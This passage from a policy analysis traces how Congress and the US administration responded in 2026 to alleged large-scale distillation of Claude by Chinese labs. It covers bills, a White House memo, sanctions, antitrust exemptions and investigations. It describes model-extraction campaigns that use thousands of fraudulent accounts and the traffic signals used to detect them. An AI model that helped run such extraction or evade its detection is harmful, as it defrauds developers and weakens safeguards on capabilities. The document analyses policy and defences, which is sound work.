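Anthropic benefits if people believe its claims, and that matters more when nobody else can check them. In a September report, it wrote that its research had found "significant uplift" from distillation with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. It added that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Both findings would strengthen its case considerably, and the second would answer the doubt about whether copying coding answers helps with biology. But the report gave no figures and did not describe the experiments, so readers cannot check either finding.

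The objection is also stronger against chip controls than against information sharing or penalties, which target copying. Chip controls hold back even Chinese labs that have never used Claude. Evidence of copying can't justify restricting those labs, so supporters of the controls have to argue that advanced Chinese AI in general is dangerous.

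## What did Congress and the administration do?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law against distillation, and the administration had announced no sanctions on any Chinese lab for copying American models. Officials had named the labs, warned other governments about them and threatened penalties. The most concrete change was a limit on renting advanced chips abroad, which does little to stop the copying. Congress drew heavily on Anthropic's February post to describe the problem, but no public document shows that the post was necessary for any of the measures.

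### The hearing and report of 16 April

The House Select Committee published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* on the day it held a hearing on the same subject. It described four ways for China to get advanced AI: buying chipmaking equipment, buying chips legally, smuggling chips, and extracting capabilities from American models by fraud. In its announcement, the House Select Committee on China recommended four bills:

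- The MATCH Act would have the government seek matching export restrictions from allies, then close any remaining gaps on its own.
- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require a licence for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern.
- The SCALE Act would limit chip exports according to how much China can produce itself.
- The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department restrict cloud access in the way it restricts exports.

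These bills would make it harder for Chinese labs to train and run models, but not to collect Claude's answers.

Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the witnesses at the hearing whether distillation was the most significant threat, according to the House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings called it "a major issue" but ranked access to computing power alongside it. Yusuf Mahmood worried about model weights, the trained parameters, which he said American companies could not protect if the Chinese government decided to steal them. Losing the weights would be far worse than distillation, since the thief would have the whole model and wouldn't need to train a copy. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said leading AI researchers consistently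 gave him two reasons for China's rapid progress: distillation and American chips.

Khanna also raised domestic AI regulation, asking whether CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, should be stronger. Mahmood suggested a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, worried that the United States was giving up its role in the international bodies that oversee AI. André Carson of Indiana raised a matter unrelated to Anthropic's February post. He asked whether China would hold back a model as powerful as Mythos Preview, as Anthropic had done after announcing it the week before.

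### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had introduced a bill aimed directly at distillation the day before the hearing, with John Moolenaar as a co-sponsor. The text he introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), calls the offence a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, in any one of these ways:

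1. getting round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions
2. using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
3. breaking terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs

Under the bill, officials could infer the purpose from signs such as the volume and pattern of requests, their focus on particular skills, the use of coordinated accounts, and a match between the traffic and another model's development schedule. Anthropic's February post had used the same signs, including a comparison of MiniMax's traffic with that company's product roadmap, so the bill's drafters had very probably read it.

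The bill also covers resellers. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly supplies accounts to people whom a model's location rules exclude. It exempts services that only help people in excluded countries reach the internet for free expression.

The bill applies only to foreigners, so it would not cover an American company that copied Claude. Its "entities of concern" include companies from China and Russia, as well as any foreign person who carries out such an attack, so a French company could be covered. SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought its transcripts of Claude's answers, might not be covered, because the definition of an attack depends on querying the model.

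If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to work out which labs and resellers were responsible for the attacks and whether any government had helped them. It would publish a list of the attackers on its website. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department would have to report to Congress and publish advice on defending against the attacks. It would also have to set up a confidential channel for American labs to report attacks.

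Within the same 210 days, a committee of officials would have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but only those identified for attacks that took place after the first assessment was finished. The campaigns Anthropic reported in February would therefore not require a vote. They might not qualify for the public list either, because it covers attacks "in the past year". The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill before approving it and may have fixed this. Either way, the Commerce Department could still use its existing powers.

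The bill says the president "may" freeze a lab's or reseller's American property and ban dealings with it under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions law. It sets no fine or prison term for distillation itself. The penalties would apply to people who break those sanctions, such as an American banker who knowingly moves a blocked lab's money. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

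Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends the word "may", because a president who is free to hold off can bargain with the labs. It also argues that the compulsory assessment would be useful. The public record doesn't show how much any particular lab depends on distillation, and most of what is known comes from the companies that say they are victims. An official assessment could fill that gap. This is the best argument for the bill, since the president and the Commerce Department can already impose most of the penalties without it.

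The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS. In June Huizenga offered the whole bill, under the same name, as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Offering an amendment doesn't mean the House adopts it. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A month later Hansen was still urging the government to pass Huizenga's bill (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*). The bill had not become law by early December, and its best chance this year was the final defence bill, which congressional leaders had yet to release.

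### Would the bill hurt research?

The main complaint about the bill is about the third part of its definition. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the criticisms, points out that terms of service are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. If breaking them is enough to make someone an attacker, American AI companies can widen the offence by rewriting their terms.

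Suppose a doctoral student in Germany trains a small research model on the answers of an American model whose terms forbid it. Even if she uses her own name and pays for her own account, she has carried out a "model extraction attack" under the bill as introduced, and because she is a foreigner, that makes her an "entity of concern". Officials are unlikely to freeze her bank account, but if the State Department read the law literally, it would have to identify people like her in its assessment. Her university's lawyers might also tell her to choose another topic.

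The critics want the definition to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That would be better, because it would still cover the campaigns Anthropic described, which used thousands of false accounts, but not the student. It would also not cover a Chinese lab that signed up openly, but Anthropic could refuse to serve that lab or sue it for breach of contract.

The critics also want explicit protection for open-source and safety research, and a public summary of the evidence against everyone on the attackers' list. The summary would be harder to add because the bill forbids the State Department to publish a company's confidential information without permission, and Anthropic has kept its logs private. Under the bill as written, the government could put a lab on a public list based largely on a competitor's claims.

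None of these criticisms is an objection to having a law. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, calls the bill "a strong starting point". Industry groups worried about the cost to American cloud companies of checking whether their customers have links to a listed lab. Just Security considers this concern legitimate and wants the government to give companies time to wind down existing business.

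### The White House memo of 23 April

The day after the committee's vote, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued the memo that accused foreigners "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. According to Just Security, it committed the administration to four things:

- telling American AI companies what the government knows about the campaigns and who is behind them
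- helping the companies coordinate with one another
- working out best practices for defence with them
- exploring ways to hold the foreign companies accountable

In the memo, the White House backed an accusation that had until then come mainly from companies and Congress. The memo imposed no penalty. IAPS wanted the White House to say which legal powers it meant to use, since the memo's word "explore" commits it to very little.

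On 24 April, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Anthropic had named the same three companies two months earlier, whereas OpenAI's memo had focused mainly on DeepSeek. The choice of names is the best sign that Anthropic's post influenced American diplomacy, although the government may also have had its own intelligence about all three.

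Moolenaar welcomed the White House memo without mentioning Anthropic. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration’s Actions to Stop China’s AI Theft* (2026), he said the memo complemented his committee's work, and he pointed to the April report, whose account of the Claude campaigns came from Anthropic's post.

*Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry. Chan told O'Brien that finding unauthorised distillation among so many legitimate requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". He thought the government could help most by getting the American labs to share what they find.

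### The investigation of American companies

On 29 April Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to two American companies that used Chinese models. Anysphere had built its Composer 2 coding model on one of Moonshot's, and Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was "fast and cheap". The committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) gave as one reason for the urgency that Chinese models had reportedly gone from about 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later.

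This shifted pressure from the Chinese labs to the American companies using their models. Congress has little power over Moonshot, but it can demand documents from Airbnb and embarrass it in public. If American companies stopped using copied models, the labs would have less to gain from copying.

The investigation is more clearly linked to Anthropic in the documents than anything else Congress did. The letter to Anysphere repeated Anthropic's total of 16 million exchanges and cited its post, though it cited OpenAI's memo first. The chairmen also had reasons besides distillation, including censorship in Chinese models and the danger of relying on foreign software.

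### The accusation against Moonshot

The administration made its most serious accusation on 21 July, a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese labs that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was "finding watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, as Fedasiuk recounts. A watermark is usually a hidden statistical pattern that a developer deliberately puts into a model's text. Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude. That wouldn't show who had collected Claude's answers or whether they had used false accounts.

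The next day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, for Kimi K3. He said the company had built a sophisticated platform to do so without being caught. He also accused it of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand.

According to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers had been used to train Kimi K3. Researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time to do this. The Commerce Department had restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, and the restrictions were in force for part of the period before Kimi K3 came out. The timing makes Kratsios's claim doubtful but not impossible, because a lab can fine-tune a nearly finished model on copied answers quite quickly. Four members of Congress from both parties asked the department to explain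 its legal authority and technical tests for the 12 June order (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

Kratsios was probably right that Moonshot was copying Claude that summer, judging by Anthropic's September figures. He may have been wrong that the model was Fable, since Anthropic did not describe any attempt by Moonshot to copy it, although the September advisory repeated his claim.

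On the separate accusation about chips, Moonshot probably broke no export rule in force in July if it rented them from a data centre in Thailand. If it bought them, directly or through a front company, the seller may have needed a licence. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules for five countries, including Thailand. There is no public evidence that the department had Moonshot in mind, though it could have.

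Moonshot does not seem to have answered Kratsios in public, though China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation.

No sanctions on Moonshot are publicly known to have followed. In mid-November Hansen was still asking the government to put the accused labs on the Entity List, which already included Zhipu. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban probably costs DeepSeek little, because it sells mostly to other customers.

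### Sanctions and talks with Beijing

The government already had the Entity List and broad sanctions powers, so it didn't need a new law to act. Diplomacy probably better explains why it held back. Chan said in April that President Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before his visit to Beijing in May, and officials had already put off blacklisting DeepSeek for fear of provoking China.

Sanctions could also damage talks on AI safety. The United States has good reason to want Chinese labs to test their models and hold back dangerous ones, but sanctions would hit those same labs. A lab cut off from American banks and chips would have less reason to share test results or delay a release, and Beijing could refuse to discuss safety until the sanctions ended.

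Just Security argues that sanctions and diplomacy can work together. The United States could tell Beijing what penalties further copying would bring, and agree not to escalate if the Chinese labs stopped using false accounts and let someone verify that they had. This would work only if the labs believed the threat. Anthropic's figures suggest they didn't, since the company counted far more copying between May and July, after the White House memo, than it had reported in February.

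Some people objected to a hard line for other reasons. At another Select Committee hearing on 25 June, some witnesses cautioned against broad measures aimed at China (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Software developers who rely on Chinese models also opposed restricting them, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use them. Fedasiuk would sanction labs for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. That would spare ordinary research but still put the talks at risk, because the sanctioned labs would be among China's most important.

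Lobbying for tougher measures also continued. In June, FDD Action (2026) organised a coalition letter asking Congress to put several AI export controls into the defence bill. The letter listed distillation among the ways China was closing the gap, along with smuggling, remote cloud access and Chinese chipmaking.

### New bills in the autumn

In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Companies such as Airbnb choose Chinese models because they are good and cheap, and the bill would address that reason.

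Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides proposed the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. Its definition might be better than Huizenga's, because technical staff would write it and could revise it. The bill includes no penalties. Its sponsors evidently thought that formal guidance was still missing six months after the White House promised to develop best practices.

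Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, told Johnson that China could choose to stay six to twelve months behind, copy American models for 5 to 10% of the cost, and then "leapfrog" the United States once American investment faltered. The first two steps are plausible, but leapfrogging would be much harder because a lab can't copy improvements that nobody has made yet. Whitesides, a California Democrat, argued more modestly that each month of delay gives the United States time to build safeguards.

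### The joint report of 20 November

Garbarino and Moolenaar published the results of their investigation in November. It had grown to include DoorDash and looked at whether American businesses have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

One of the report's five findings is about distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee attributed much of China's apparent progress to copying and wrote that American firms "are helping supply the data that trains PRC models". If so, Congress could deal with part of the problem by regulating American companies, which is much easier than punishing labs in China.

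The other findings mostly concern the spread of Chinese models. The committees compared it to the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They argued that a model would be even harder to trace and remove. The comparison is fair about cost and delay, but an open-weight model can run on an American company's own computers without connecting to its developer, which reduces some of the dangers that Huawei's equipment posed.

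The committees made 12 recommendations. On distillation, they wanted the government to share threat information, strengthen defences and "impose costs on illicit extraction". They devoted about five pages to the first two and about one to the last of these. The other recommendations, according to Smalley, include an American open-weight initiative, an "AI bill of materials" that would show which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

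The ban would take customers away from any Chinese lab, whether or not it had copied Claude. The committees were evidently not just following Anthropic's wishes, because Anthropic would not obviously welcome the open-weight initiative. Anthropic keeps its own models closed, so good free American models would compete with Claude much as Chinese ones do.

### What became of Anthropic's requests

Counting chip sales and chip rentals separately, Anthropic made five requests in its June letter. The table shows where each stood in early December.

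| Request | Done | Proposed but not law |
|---|---|---|
| Share intelligence about copying with AI companies | White House commitment in April, public advisory in September | Confidential channel to the Commerce Department, in Huizenga's bill |
| Clarify antitrust rules | No new guidance known | Schiff and Banks's exemption, extension of the 2015 cyber information-sharing law |
| Limit sales of advanced chips to China | No new limit, and the government still considers H200 sales case by case | Ban on Blackwell sales, in the defence bill |
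| Limit the renting of chips abroad | Commerce Department rule in November | Remote Access Security Act |
| Penalise firms that copy | No sanctions for copying known | Huizenga's bill, Hagerty and Kim's planned amendment |

The White House committed to sharing intelligence seven weeks before the June letter, so the letter cannot have caused that commitment. The February post, OpenAI's memo and the government's own information could all have contributed, but no source separates their effects.

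Two of the chip bills predate Anthropic's accusations. Members of Congress introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted for the AI OVERWATCH Act in January. Anthropic's evidence gave supporters a new argument for policies they already wanted. The November rule on renting came five months after the letter, but there is no public evidence that the letter prompted it.

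The penalties in Huizenga's bill closely match what Anthropic requested in June, but he had introduced the bill in April, and a House committee had approved it before Anthropic made that request. The bill's list of suspicious signs suggests that the February post was a source for its wording. Huizenga might have acted without the post, though, since OpenAI had told Congress about Chinese distillation first.

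The government has done least on the antitrust request, although granting it would require very little. The Law Reform Institute, which employs the writer of the Just Security article, had already asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance in the spring. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about the rules was limiting what the American labs told one another about distillation.

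On 13 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the defence bill that would create a legal exemption for companies sharing information about AI security risks (Congressional Record, 2026). The exemption would cover information exchanged in good faith, including about "systematic querying" meant to distil a model. A company that relied on it in court would have to prove its good faith, and the attorney general could ask a judge to stop any sharing that harmed competition. The Senate set the amendment aside the same day without a vote.

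The amendment might not give the labs everything they want. It covers unauthorised access that benefits a hostile government or a company that such a government owns, controls or directs. Moonshot is a private company, and the US agencies said only that Beijing was "likely" aware of the copying, so the labs might have to argue that the copying creates a substantial risk of something worse, such as a cyberweapon. The exemption for sharing information excludes boycotts, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could compare lists of suspicious accounts but could not safely agree to refuse the same customers. That limit would protect people whom one lab suspects by mistake.

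A separate part of the amendment goes beyond distillation and would let AI companies agree to delay or limit the release of a dangerous model if they told the attorney general first.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from antitrust claims when they exchange information about cyber threats, is due to expire in December 2026. It may cover some of what the labs share about false accounts. The House's defence bill would extend the act to 2035, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't extend it through this bill or another, the labs could have less legal protection for sharing information than they had when Anthropic asked for more.
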